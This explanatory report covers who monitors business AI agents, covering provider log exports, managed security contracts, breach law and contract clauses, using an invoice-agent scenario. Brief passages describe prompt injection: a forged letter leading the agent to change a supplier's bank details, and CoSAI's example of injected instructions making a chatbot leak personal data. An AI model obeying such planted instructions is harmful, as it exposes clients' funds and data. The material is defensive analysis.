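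Azure works the same way for OpenAI's models, since Microsoft hosts them and gives OpenAI no access to prompts or outputs. With Claude on Azure, however, Anthropic operates the model and is the "data processor", the legal term for a firm that handles data on another's behalf. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that even when Claude runs on Azure's machines, Anthropic may review flagged content there and stores filter scores and identifiers on its own systems. InfoQ (2026) quotes an anonymous Reddit user who says a client, a large Dutch bank, forbids Claude through Microsoft's service over such concerns. That is thin evidence about banks in general, but it illustrates why a client should ask who operates the model. Google's cloud sells Claude with either Anthropic or Google as the processor.

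### What clients can export

Providers also let business clients download records of their own use through "compliance interfaces". OpenAI offers one to organizations on its Enterprise and Edu plans. For Codex, its coding agent, the export includes prompts and responses, along with the user, time and model, according to OpenAI's *Governance*. OpenAI keeps these audit logs for up to 30 days, so a client that wants a longer history has to copy them regularly. Anthropic keeps its activity feed for six years. It also keeps transcripts of sessions run on employees' computers with Claude Code or Cowork, its agent for office work, for six years unless the client sets another period.

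The gaps matter most for agents that a firm has built or bought. OpenAI leaves out Codex sessions that sign in with an API key. For firms that call Claude from their own software, Anthropic's export covers logins and settings changes but not exchanges between the user and the model. The export starts only when the client enables it. When Anthropic added Claude Code and Cowork sessions, it excluded those run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. For Claude on Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic advises clients to keep at least 30 days of their own logs.

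A client should also test whether its export contains the model's reasoning. The prompt and response alone may prove that the invoice agent copied the wrong number, but they may not show whether the model detected something odd about the letter and went ahead anyway.

Some clients can also see who has read their data. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that records each time an Anthropic employee views a client's content, but not automatic processing. Log entries are exported after the event, so clients cannot use them to block anything. A separate Anthropic feature sends each covered prompt to the client's own security server, which can reject it before the model processes it.

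Only the account holder can use these tools. The wholesaler that bought an invoice agent has no account with the model provider, so it cannot download the agent's prompts or reject them. It sees only the records the vendor shares, which may be none unless the contract includes access to the agent's decision logs.

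## Managed security services: paying another firm to watch

A wholesaler that never sees its invoice agent's prompts still has its own records, such as sign-ins, changed bank details and payments, but it may have nobody to read them overnight. Firms had this problem long before they bought agents, and many pay a managed security provider to watch their systems for attacks. A managed security provider is one kind of managed service provider, a firm that runs part of another firm's IT under contract.

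### What the contract has to settle

The client decides which logs to send, usually sign-in records, firewall logs, and alerts from laptops and servers. Providers often charge by the volume of logs or the number of machines, which gives the client a reason to leave some out. If the wholesaler leaves out its accounting system, the round-the-clock monitoring it pays for will miss everything the invoice agent does there.

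The logs may be stored on the provider's platform or on one that the client owns and the provider's analysts sign in to. A client that owns the platform keeps its logs when it changes providers. If the provider owns the platform, the contract needs to specify how long the provider stores the logs and whether the client can take a usable copy when it leaves.

Automatic rules pick out suspicious events, and the provider's analysts dismiss the false alarms and pass on the rest. The analysts know what attacks look like but not what is normal at the wholesaler. A sign-in from Lisbon may come from a thief or from an accountant on holiday, and someone at the wholesaler has to be available to say which.

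Contracts usually set a deadline for the provider to escalate an alert to the client, with a shorter deadline for serious alerts. A client is better off if the deadline runs from the moment the software raises the alert. If a 15-minute deadline runs instead from the moment an analyst rates the alert critical, the alert can wait unread for two hours and the provider can still meet the deadline.

Pre-approved containment is a list of steps that the provider may take without asking, such as cutting a laptop off from the network, disabling an ordinary employee's account or blocking an address. Clients tend to exclude anything that could halt the business. Locking one clerk out by mistake wastes an hour's work, but disconnecting a warehouse system the week before Christmas could do more damage than the attack. Waiting for permission, however, can make the response too late. In the Drift thefts,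 one of Darktrace's clients had set its software to wait for a person's confirmation, and the intruder finished in under a minute.

The client is generally still responsible for notifying regulators. Under EU data protection law, for example, the firm that decides how to use personal data must normally report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A company handling the data on its behalf must tell that firm about a breach "without undue delay". The security provider supplies the facts, and the client and its lawyers decide whether those facts amount to a reportable breach.

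### One alert on a Saturday night

Suppose a thief steals the invoice agent's access token. The wholesaler sends its accounting system's logs to a managed security provider, and the contract lets the provider disable service accounts outside office hours. The times are illustrative.

| Time | Security provider | Wholesaler and agent vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | A rule flags svc-invoice connecting from a new address. | |
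| 02:16 | An analyst opens the alert. The address is not on the agent vendor's list. | |
| 02:21 | The account begins to export every supplier record. The analyst rates the alert critical. | |
| 02:23 | The analyst disables the account. | The agent can no longer enter the accounting system. |
| 02:30 | The analyst phones the first contact, who does not answer. | |
| 02:42 | The analyst reaches the second contact. | The finance director agrees to keep the account disabled. |
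| 03:15 | | The director asks the vendor to check its own log. |
| 08:30 | The provider sends a timeline and a list of the exported records. | The vendor confirms that its agent made no requests that night. |
| 11:00 | | The wholesaler's lawyer considers whether to notify the data protection authority. |

The export runs for two minutes, but it would have run for 21 if the analyst had needed permission. The quick response depends on someone having already obtained the vendor's list of addresses and put a second phone number in the contract.

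The vendor's answer also matters, because the provider can see that the address is wrong, but only the vendor can confirm whether it moved the agent to a new server on Friday without telling anyone. If the vendor has no emergency line, the wholesaler may spend the weekend without its invoice agent while it waits for an answer.

### What five countries' agencies advised in 2022

In May 2022, cyber security agencies from the UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint advice for managed service providers and their clients, in response to reports of increasing attacks on providers. Providers are attractive targets because they have access to many clients. The advice, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*, covers both the provider's work and the client's contract.

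The agencies recommend keeping the most important logs for at least six months, because victims can take months to detect an incident. Several records in the earlier cases would not have been kept that long, including Railway's audit entries on its cheaper plans and the detailed event logs that Salesforce provides at no extra charge.

They also want clients to be able to see what the provider does. A provider should log activity on the systems it uses to deliver the service. If a client hires the provider to do the monitoring, the contract should let the client see the provider's presence, activities and connections in the client's network. The client should also make sure somebody audits the provider's accounts. This is sensible because an intruder who takes over the provider gets the provider's permissions, and the provider may be the last to notice.

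Contracts should require the provider to notify the client of suspected as well as confirmed incidents on its own infrastructure, and specify how and when it must report incidents affecting the client. The requirement to report suspected incidents helps only once the provider suspects something. An intruder was in Salesloft's GitHub account from March 2025, and the clients heard nothing until August.

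The NCSC and its partners ask that each contract specify whether the provider or the client is responsible for tasks such as detection and incident response. Providers should explain which services the client is buying and which it is not. The agencies add that firms can overlook the provider's accounts when a contract ends, much as Zscaler left Drift's token active.

The advice expressly excludes cloud services, including software that clients rent over the internet, which is how many vendors sell agents. Most of the advice would still suit those services. The same five countries' agencies have since published guidance on adopting AI agents. According to *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, the agencies consider many of the risks familiar, including access control and supply chains, but warn that agents can act unpredictably and that it may be harder to establish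 when and how something went wrong.

### Target, 2013: an alert that nobody acted on

The American retailer Target had good monitoring when thieves broke into its payment systems in November 2013. According to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation published the following March, Target had recently installed malware-detection software from the security company FireEye for $1.6 million, and specialists in Bangalore watched its computers around the clock. On 30 November, the software detected the program the thieves had installed to send card numbers out of the network. The specialists alerted Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which took no effective action. More alerts followed on 2 December.

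Target removed the malware on 15 December, three days after the US Justice Department contacted it. By then the thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers.

Target later said that its staff had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. This is less damning than ignoring an alarm, and it is believable, since a large retailer's security staff see a great many alerts and most are harmless. Bloomberg also reported that the FireEye software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off. Security teams often do this with a new tool because they want to make the final decision themselves, and in this case Target's team made the wrong one.

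Bloomberg describes the Bangalore specialists as Target's team, so they may have been its own employees in India rather than a contractor's. They still could not act themselves. Their task was to tell Minneapolis, and they did so promptly. Under a contract that measured only escalation times, their response on 30 November would have counted as a success.

A better clause would keep a critical alert open until a named person at the client recorded a decision and a reason. If nobody did so within a set time, the provider would call someone more senior or carry out a containment step the client had approved in advance. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for severe alerts, adopted after the Hugging Face intrusion, works similarly. At Target, such a rule would have required anyone who decided not to act to record that decision under their own name.

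### Clorox v. Cognizant: a dispute about what the client bought

Clorox, the American bleach maker, had outsourced its IT help desk to Cognizant, a large IT services company. In August 2023, a cyberattack disrupted Clorox's production for weeks. Atkins (2025) reports in *Clorox's $380M Suit Says Cognizant Gave Hackers Passwords* that Clorox sued Cognizant for $380 million in a California state court on 22 July 2025.

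Clorox alleges that the attacker phoned the help desk and asked for access. In its complaint, Clorox says "Cognizant handed the credentials right over", as quoted in a Reuters report carried by the insurance publication Carrier Management (2025). The complaint includes partial transcripts of three calls. Clorox says Cognizant's staff did not follow the procedure it had given them for checking callers' identities. It also alleges that Cognizant slowed the recovery, for example by failing to deactivate certain accounts.

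Cognizant replies that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity and that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services which Cognizant reasonably performed". It accuses Clorox of trying to shift the blame for its own failures.

In March 2026, a judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The ruling does not establish that Clorox's account is true.

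Cognizant's answer would be strong if Clorox were complaining only that nobody detected the intruder once it was inside. Watching for attacks is the job of a security operations centre, which a client has to buy separately from a help desk. The answer is weaker against the main allegation, because checking who is calling before resetting a password is part of running a help desk, whatever the contract calls it. If the transcripts are accurate and complete, Clorox's complaint is about how Cognizant did the work it admits it was hired to do.

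The evidence is divided between client and provider, much as it is with an agent. Clorox's own logs would presumably show an ordinary password reset by an authorized help desk. The record of the call would show the reason for the reset and the missing identity check. A client that reviewed only its own logs would have had little reason to object to any of the resets. The client could have listened to a sample of calls, or made its system hold each reset of a powerful account until the employee's manager confirmed it. An agent that resets passwords would need the same controls, because a persuasive message can mislead it too.

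### New duties in law

Legislators have begun to impose some of these duties by law, so that they don't depend on what each client can negotiate. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers managed service providers and managed security providers of medium size or larger. They must manage the risks to their own systems and report significant incidents to the authorities, giving an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Where appropriate, they must also tell the recipients of their services without undue delay. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law. The directive also requires the firms it covers to manage the security of their direct suppliers, so a hospital or power company that buys an agent has to consider the vendor's security. A separate,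 stricter EU regulation covers banks.

The UK government introduced a bill with similar rules in November 2025. The Commons passed it in June 2026 and sent it to the Lords (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). It is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take the bill up again on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Even after it passes, many of the main changes will need further regulations before they take effect (the law firm Travers Smith, *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*).

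The bill also sets deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for reports to the regulator. It covers significant incidents that have compromised a system's security without yet disrupting any service, which helps with intrusions like the one at Salesloft. Providers must then identify and inform the customers that the incident has probably harmed. But according to Business Quarter, this duty arises after the provider has submitted its full report, so a customer could wait three days or more. A client that would need to cancel a stolen token should have a contract that requires the provider to call immediately.

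Whether these rules apply to an agent vendor depends on what its agent does. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) defines a managed service as the ongoing management of a customer's IT systems, under a contract, by someone who connects to or otherwise accesses systems the customer relies on. Help desks and security operations centres qualify, but software sold as a product does not, even if the seller occasionally updates it remotely. Small providers are exempt unless the authorities designate them as critical suppliers.

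A vendor whose agent resets employees' passwords or runs a client's cloud servers looks very much like a managed service provider under this definition. The invoice agent is harder to classify because its vendor connects to the wholesaler's accounting system every day but manages only the supplier records there, while others manage the system itself. That vendor might instead fall under the existing rules for cloud services, a separate category.

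Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). She said her amendment was meant to find out whether the bill covers language models and chatbots. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government proposed its own amendment on 19 October, intended to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent repeats. The government left the details to later regulations and a consultation with industry.

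### Watching a client's systems or one's own product

An agent vendor that monitors its agent serves many clients at once, as a managed security provider does, which makes it a similar target. The UK government cites two cases. In Operation Cloud Hopper, attackers compromised several managed service providers and reached their clients' data. In 2024, an incident involving a provider exposed the payroll details of around 270,000 serving military personnel, reservists and veterans. The Drift thefts followed the same pattern.

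A security provider that discovers an intruder shows the client that its fee was worth paying, however, while an agent vendor that discovers its agent has been miscopying account numbers has found evidence for a claim against itself. The vendor may still report the fault promptly to protect its reputation or comply with its contract. But Microsoft repaired the gap in Copilot's audit log and decided not to tell customers, and a smaller vendor with one product would have more to lose. Security providers also have their own interests to protect when the failure is theirs, as the dispute between Clorox and Cognizant illustrates.

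They also look for different things. Conventional security monitoring is good at detecting a stranger using the agent's account but poor at detecting the agent's own mistakes. If a forged letter leads the invoice agent to change the timber merchant's bank details, a security analyst will see a valid token, the usual address and one changed record during office hours, and will have no reason to call anyone. The vendor has the letter and the agent's planned step to examine, but it does not know the merchant either.

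Pre-approved containment carries over better. A wholesaler could authorize the vendor in advance to pause the agent whenever it changes more than five suppliers' bank details in an hour, or whenever someone asks it in a letter to ignore its instructions. Pausing the agent at the vendor's end is also less disruptive than disabling svc-invoice, which other programs may use. The limits on speed are the same as in security work, so the pre-approved step has to be an automatic block when an action is as fast as the deletion at PocketOS.

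techUK (2026), the British technology trade association, argued in a July opinion piece that accountability is passing from clients to technology suppliers as agents run parts of clients' businesses, and that it is reaching "firms that were never structured to hold it". Suppliers have an obvious interest in the subject, and a contract can still leave most of the risk with the client, but the point about structure is fair. A company that has sold ordinary software may have a support desk that opens at nine and no one whose job is to decide at 02:23 whether to suspend a client's agent.

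### Hiring a third firm to watch the agent

The client can also pay for monitoring by a firm that sells neither the agent nor the model. How useful this is depends largely on the access the firm gets.

| Access | Who can grant it | What the third firm could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins, changes and exports under the agent's account | Client, and host platform where it holds the logs | Detect a stolen token or unusual activity |
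| The agent's inputs, planned steps and tool calls | Vendor | Work out why the agent made a change |
| Power to disable the agent's account | Client | Shut it out of one system |
| Power to pause the agent | Vendor | Stop it everywhere the client uses it |
| Business rules and people to call | Client | Question a change that looks technically normal |

The client can grant three of these without the vendor's agreement if its host platform supplies the logs. Those three cover the Saturday night theft. They could also cover the forged letter if the wholesaler gave the provider an accountant's rule, such as holding any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed that day until someone has phoned the supplier.

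The vendor has reasons to withhold the rest, since its instructions to the model may be trade secrets and the third firm might sell a competing product. As a compromise, the vendor could supply the tool calls and the documents the agent read but withhold its own instructions. The third firm could then compare the letter with the change, but it could not judge whether a badly written instruction had caused the mistake. The arrangement also puts another copy of the wholesaler's emails at a company that attackers have good reason to target.

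Reading everything would be expensive. The outside review at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits, though its transcripts were exceptionally long, whereas an agent handles an invoice in a minute or two. A firm that watched agents continuously would have to leave most of the reading to automatic rules and AI models, preferably not the model that runs the agent, and send only the doubtful cases to people.

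Parts of this service are available in 2026. Darktrace, whose software detected the misuse of Drift's credentials, already watches the accounts that agents use. Microsoft's Agent 365 covers some agents from other vendors, and Splunk sells software for monitoring AI systems, but a client that buys only software still needs people to respond to its alerts. It is much less clear how many firms, if any, offer all of the service, with both sides' records, staff on duty and authority to pause another company's agent. A security company cannot provide this unless the vendor agrees to share its records and let an outsider stop its product. A large client can insist on that agreement before it signs. The wholesaler probably cannot, but it can add the agent's account to an existing security contract, along with the vendor's addresses and emergency number.

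## Contracts for agents: from software licence to outsourcing agreement

The contract largely determines whether the wholesaler can read the vendor's log or make the vendor pause the agent. Many vendors sell agents on terms written for software that does nothing until a person clicks a button, and those terms give the client few rights to see logs or have the agent paused.

### Two forms of contract

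Under an ordinary software subscription, the client pays to use a program hosted by the vendor and is responsible for how its own staff use it. *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions*, a guide published by the law firm Mayer Brown in February 2026, proposes borrowing from business process outsourcing, in which a client hires a provider to run a task such as payroll with the provider's staff. Outsourcing contracts already cover workers who act for the client but take orders from the provider.

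| Clause | Software subscription | Outsourcing-style contract |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Access to a hosted platform | Tasks that the vendor completes, with limits on what the agent may do and points at which it must ask a person |
| Warranty (a promise about quality) | Often none; the vendor supplies the product "as is" | Work of a professional standard, by the agent as well as the vendor's staff, within the agreed limits |
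| Service level | Uptime, commonly 99.99% | Results, such as 99% of invoices processed correctly |
| Indemnity (a promise to cover outsiders' claims) | Sometimes only claims that the product infringes intellectual property | Also claims that arise when the agent exceeds its limits, unless the client misconfigured it, supplied bad data or approved the action |
| Audit | A general auditor's report for all customers | A log of every decision the agent makes, which the client may inspect |
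| Data | Sometimes a broad licence for the vendor, including for training models | The client owns inputs and outputs; no training without its consent |

An uptime promise of 99.99% allows about four minutes of downtime a month. The invoice agent was running normally when it changed the timber merchant's bank details, so the vendor had still met its uptime promise.

An outsourcing-style contract would start by defining the agent's authority. The wholesaler might let the agent match invoices and correct addresses, but require a named employee to approve new bank details. If the agent changed bank details without approval, the vendor would be in breach, even if nobody could explain the model's reasoning. Mayer Brown expects vendors to be more willing to promise that an agent will stay within its limits if the contract defines those limits precisely.

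The approval step also moves liability away from the vendor. Under the exceptions Mayer Brown suggests, the vendor's indemnity no longer applies to a change once the agent has referred it to the bookkeeper and the bookkeeper has approved it. A bookkeeper who approves forty changes a week without phoning anyone would take on the risk of them all.

Service levels for results need similar care. If the agent handles 400 invoices a month, a 99% target permits four errors, and a misspelt street counts the same as a payment to a thief. Acting on the forged letter might not count as an error, because Mayer Brown's sample measure is whether the agent processed the invoice correctly against the purchase order, and the timber merchant's invoice may match its order exactly. The wholesaler would want a separate target for bank details, such as no unapproved changes.

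The outsourcing form does not suit every product. The subscription form still makes sense when a vendor sells a general tool that clients use to build and direct their own agents. Other vendors sell a finished agent that the client can barely adjust. Cursor, whose users choose its access and run mode, is closer to a general tool, and the invoice agent is closer to a finished agent.

The evidence that clients are getting these terms is mostly lawyers' impressions. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that more deals now include accuracy thresholds and duties to correct poor output. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, lists audit rights and incident notice among the clauses that are becoming standard, and accuracy warranties among those still in dispute.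 If the guide is right, clients are finding it easier to get information about an agent than a promise that it will work.

### Who controls the agent and who bears the loss

*Agentic AI* (2026), an article by another law firm, Clifford Chance, argues that under standard terms the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves within the permissions the client has set, but the client has to answer for that behaviour if it breaks the law. The client may have no contractual right to see the logs, suspend the agent or get the supplier's help with an investigation. Standard terms also tend to exclude the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, such as lost profits and deleted data, and to cap the supplier's total liability at the fees paid.

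The wholesaler could not count on its bank to cover the loss either. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Goodwin, there is little room to dispute that someone who lets another person or an AI system use their credentials normally bears the consequences, unless they had told the bank that the credentials were no longer valid or the bank broke its own security procedures. In the invoice example the bank's position is stronger still, because the wholesaler's own payment run sent the money. A payment service can set a similar rule by contract. Under BILL's *Platform Payment Terms*, a client is responsible for every payment made by a user whom it has entitled to pay, "whether or not authorized by You".

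Vendors reply that the client chooses what the agent can access. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for their agents' actions because users decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give them. Users must also supervise the agent in proportion to the possible consequences, and monitor the accounts it pays from. Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms for its Business Edition make the client "solely responsible" for configuring, authorizing and supervising its agents, and for everything they do.

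This argument is sound where excessive access caused the harm. PocketOS left a token where its coding agent could read it, and Okta escaped the Drift theft because of a restriction it had set itself. But even a client that chooses permissions carefully does not control the vendor's instructions to the model or when the vendor replaces the model. If the invoice agent begins to misread account numbers after such a change, the wholesaler's permissions, which have not changed, are not the cause.

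A vendor can measure how many invoices in a thousand an agent misreads and promise to stay below that rate, even though nobody can predict which ones it will misread. This weakens vendors' other argument, that they cannot promise results because a model's output is probabilistic, meaning that the same input may produce different answers. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a June sequel about firms hired to build agents into a client's systems, suggests acceptance tests in which the vendor runs the agent on an agreed set of cases and must reach a stated accuracy.

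However, a vendor with a new product may not yet know its error rate, and past rates are an unreliable guide if one model update can make the agent fail for every client on the same day. The vendor has good reason to refuse unlimited liability for such failures, but much less reason to refuse to record what the agent did.

### Clauses for the invoice agent

The following clauses would cover the main gaps in the wholesaler's position. The periods are suggestions.

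| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Log content | For each task, the vendor records what the agent read, its instructions, the model and version, the model's output, and every tool call and reply, with times. |
| Retention | The vendor keeps these records for 12 months, including after the contract ends. |
| Access | The client can see tool calls and the documents behind them at any time on a read-only page. The vendor supplies the remaining records within 24 hours of a request, or four hours during an incident, in a form that ordinary software can search. |
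| Suspension | The client may pause the agent at any time without giving a reason. The pause takes effect within five minutes and covers tasks already under way. A vendor that pauses the agent phones the client at once. |
| Incident notice | The vendor tells the client within 24 hours of suspecting a stolen credential, a fault that may have affected the client's records, or a gap in the log, even if it found the problem at another client. |
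| Evidence | Once either firm reports an incident, the vendor deletes no related records until the client agrees in writing. It asks the model provider to do the same. |
| Subcontractors | The vendor names the model provider and every other firm that handles the client's data, gives 30 days' notice of a change, and answers for their work as for its own. |

The list of records is reasonable. Mayer Brown recommends much the same records for agents built by outside firms, plus test results and signs that the agent's performance is drifting. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025), a law firm's guide to agents that make payments, also recommends logging the agent's actions and having a person review large or risky payments.

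If the vendor regards its instructions to the model as a trade secret, a reasonable compromise would be to record them but show them only to an independent investigator after an incident.

If the bookkeeper noticed the new account number at 15:00, no realistic deadline for access would have stopped the payment at 16:00. The read-only page might have helped, since the bookkeeper could have found the letter there in a few minutes. Otherwise the wholesaler has to hold the payment on its own authority and wait for the log.

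The wholesaler can already disable svc-invoice, but pausing the agent at the vendor's end also keeps it out of the mailbox and leaves other programs running. Vendors may worry that clients will pause the agent to avoid paying, so the contract can require the client to keep paying the fee during a pause unless the vendor was at fault.

The incident clause is broader than the usual duty to report a breach of personal data. It also covers faults that breach nobody's privacy, such as a copying fault or a gap in an audit log like the one in Copilot, which Microsoft decided not to tell its customers about. For a small firm, the most valuable part is probably the duty to report faults found at other clients, since the firm would otherwise be unlikely to hear of them.

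The evidence clause only helps if the model provider has records to preserve. Under zero data retention it will have few or none, so the wholesaler should ask about data retention before signing.

The subcontractor clause is the hardest to get in full. An agent vendor with a few dozen staff cannot make a large model provider accept a four-hour deadline, so by agreeing to the clause it would promise something it can't deliver. Mayer Brown expects firms that install agents to resist guaranteeing tools they do not control. A contract can still make them responsible for monitoring those tools and having a fallback when they fail. The wholesaler could accept the same compromise.

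### What vendors' published terms contain

Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), dated 8 June, contains none of the seven clauses in full. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that writes software. It may suspend a client's access at its "sole discretion" for several reasons, including a security risk. The agreement gives the client no matching right to order a pause, and no right to the agent's logs or to an audit. The client is also responsible for backing up its own data. Contractors who receive confidential information must keep it confidential, which is a small part of the subcontractor clause. A client would need to check Cognition's separately published data processing addendum and security page for further duties, such as notice of a data breach.

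The agreement defines the agent's "Output" to include its actions, and requires the client to judge whether output is suitable before using it. This is reasonable for code, because a programmer can read a suggested change before accepting it. The requirement is much harder to apply to actions. If an agent deletes a volume in nine seconds, the client can't evaluate that output until the volume is gone.

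Cognition provides the service "as is" and generally caps liability at the fees for the previous 12 months, or twice that for breaches of confidentiality, including data breaches. The caps do not apply to gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct. A cap of this size is common. Common Paper, which publishes standard contracts, reports that 99% of software subscription agreements set the cap as a multiple of fees, and that 96% set it at one times fees.

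A firm could not run the invoice agent under Cognition's standard terms alone, because clients agree not to submit bank account numbers without a separate written agreement. The terms suit a coding agent, and a vendor of invoice agents would need different ones. Cognition's order form takes precedence over the standard terms, so a client with enough bargaining power can negotiate additions there.

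Some of the missing clauses appear in other vendors' terms. Trunk, which sells tools for software developers, remains liable for everything its subcontractors do and binds them in writing to the main terms of its agreement. OpenAI says that administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to see logs of their employees' use, but sets no deadline or retention period there. The *Online terms* of PolyAI, which sells voice agents, require the client to report errors to PolyAI promptly. A client should ask PolyAI to accept the same duty to report errors, since PolyAI will often know about them first.

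### Where the 17% figure comes from

Writers on AI contracts often cite a statistic that only 17% of these contracts warrant that the product will comply with its documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary software subscriptions. It comes from Olga Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an undated article for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology. Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and TermScout's *Contract Clause Database* page now names Mack as the company's chief executive.

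The article describes "a sampling of contracts from various AI vendors" but does not give their number, their dates or the method of selection. If the sample was only a few dozen contracts, the true share could be well above or below 17%. This figure is easy to confuse with the article's other 17%, which is the share of AI contracts that commit the vendor to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of software subscriptions.

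A more detailed analysis by TermScout suggests that results depend heavily on whether the sample consists of vendors' first drafts or signed deals. Of 586 contracts drafted by vendors, 34% warranted that the product would match its documentation, some with exceptions, compared with 68% of 90 negotiated contracts. The analysis covers software generally, and the deals that firms negotiate are probably larger than average. But if Mack's sample consisted of published terms, as seems likely, it is weak evidence of what a client can get by asking.

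The warranty may also protect clients less than it appears to. If the documentation warns that the agent can make mistakes and that users should check its work, an agent that miscopies an account number is behaving as documented. The 17% figure is reasonable evidence that AI vendors were promising less than other software vendors when Mack wrote. It does not measure how many clients have useful protection or what agent contracts contain in late 2026.

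### CoSAI's rule of one accountable party

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) offers a way to check whether a set of contracts has left a duty without an owner. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of the standards body OASIS, and its board approved the framework on 26 May. The framework divides an AI system into five layers:

1. **Business and usage:** the purposes, policies and sector rules that govern how the firm uses AI.
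2. **Information:** the data, and who may see it.
3. **Application:** the software built around the model, including an agent's tools.
4. **Platform:** the services and machines that run the model.
5. **Model provider:** the model itself and its training.

It then describes eight roles, including application developer, model provider and user, and assigns them to the layers. One firm can fill several roles. For example, the invoice agent's vendor is the application developer and may also provide the agent platform, while the wholesaler is both the user and the body that governs use. The central rule is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party".

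CoSAI illustrates this with a customer-service chatbot. An attacker types instructions that get past the chatbot's safeguards and make it reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for how easily such instructions mislead the model and for documenting that weakness, and the cloud platform for keeping its customers' systems apart so that the leak cannot spread. The application developer is accountable for the safeguards and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organization using the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having an incident procedure.

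This is useful for organizing repairs, because each firm has something specific to fix and none can settle the matter by blaming another, but it is less useful while the leak is happening. The example does not assign anyone to notice that the chatbot is giving out personal data. The framework requires developers to build a way for a person to stop an agent, and makes the client accountable for the rules on using that mechanism. For detecting and containing this leak, however, the appendix gives readers a prompt for asking an AI model who owns each step.

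The framework also departs from its own rule. It grades agents by autonomy, from level 0, where the agent only provides information, to level 5, where it makes decisions by itself across several areas of the business. At levels 4 and 5, the agent platform's provider and the application developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour. A table of evidence likewise lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. The invoice agent, which works alone and refers only exceptions to a person, would be at about level 4. If its vendor built it on another company's agent platform, two firms would be accountable for its behaviour, and each could tell the wholesaler that the other was responsible.

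CoSAI leaves it to law and contracts to set the consequences for a firm that fails in its duty. Its division of duties also does not bind outsiders. The framework mentions an airline customer who relied on a chatbot's wrong account of a fare policy. The airline had to pay $812.02, regardless of who had built the chatbot.

### One accountable party and two parties watching

Client and vendor can both monitor an agent without breaking this rule if the contract divides "monitoring" into specific activities. The vendor can be accountable for checking that each tool call matches the document behind it, and the wholesaler for checking new bank details with suppliers.

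When two firms are accountable for the same check, each may assume that the other is doing it, and can say so afterwards. If the wholesaler wants to back up its vendor's tool-call check with its own review, the contract should make the vendor accountable for the check and provide that the wholesaler's review does not reduce the vendor's duty.

Often neither firm is responsible for comparing their records, because a division by layers can easily leave out a task that needs records from two layers. Such a comparison could have exposed the Drift theft. The wholesaler's contract should therefore name one firm to compare the records and require the other to supply its own.

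### Giving each duty to whoever can perform it most cheaply

The firms still have to decide which single party should own each duty. A standard answer in the economics of law, associated with Guido Calabresi's work on accidents, is to choose the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The table applies this rule to the invoice agent, using invented annual costs.

| Duty | Cost if the wholesaler does it | Cost if the vendor does it, per client |
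|---|---|---|
| Phone suppliers to confirm new bank details | €300 | €1,500 |
| Keep the agent's decision log | €2,000 | €100 |
| Test the agent after each model change | €4,000 | €50 |

The wholesaler knows its suppliers and has their phone numbers. The vendor already produces the log, and one test serves all its clients. If the wholesaler did everything, the cost would be €6,300, and if the vendor did everything, €1,650. Giving each duty to whichever party can do it for less would cost €450. The vendor's extra work should not matter much, because it can charge for it. Even if it added €1,000 to its fee for the log and the tests, the wholesaler would save €5,000 on those two duties.

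Mayer Brown recommends the related principle that responsibility should follow control, so the party able to make a decision should generally bear more of the risk. That party can often take precautions at the lowest cost, so the two principles usually lead to the same result. Both support making the vendor responsible for keeping logs, testing the agent and reporting faults, and the client responsible for limiting access and checking facts about its own business.

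The argument is weaker when the party that can prevent a fault most cheaply doesn't bear the loss. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a copying fault sends €41,500 to the wrong account, and that the vendor could prevent it with a check costing €300. The expected loss is €830 a year, so the check is worth making. But if the wholesaler pays €6,000 a year for the agent and the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the vendor's expected liability is at most €120, so it saves money by skipping the check. Raising the cap would help, but a small vendor might be unable to pay. The wholesaler may do better to require the check in the contract and use its access to the log to see whether the vendor does it.

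It can also be hard to say who was in the best position to prevent a particular failure. Mayer Brown notes that an agent's behaviour may depend on the client's data, unwritten business rules, a model provider's changes and faults in other systems, and that no firm controls all of them. If the invoice agent misreads a blurred scan after a model update, the wholesaler could have supplied a clearer scan, and the vendor could have tested the new model on blurred ones. Arguing about which precaution would have been cheaper may cost more than taking either one.

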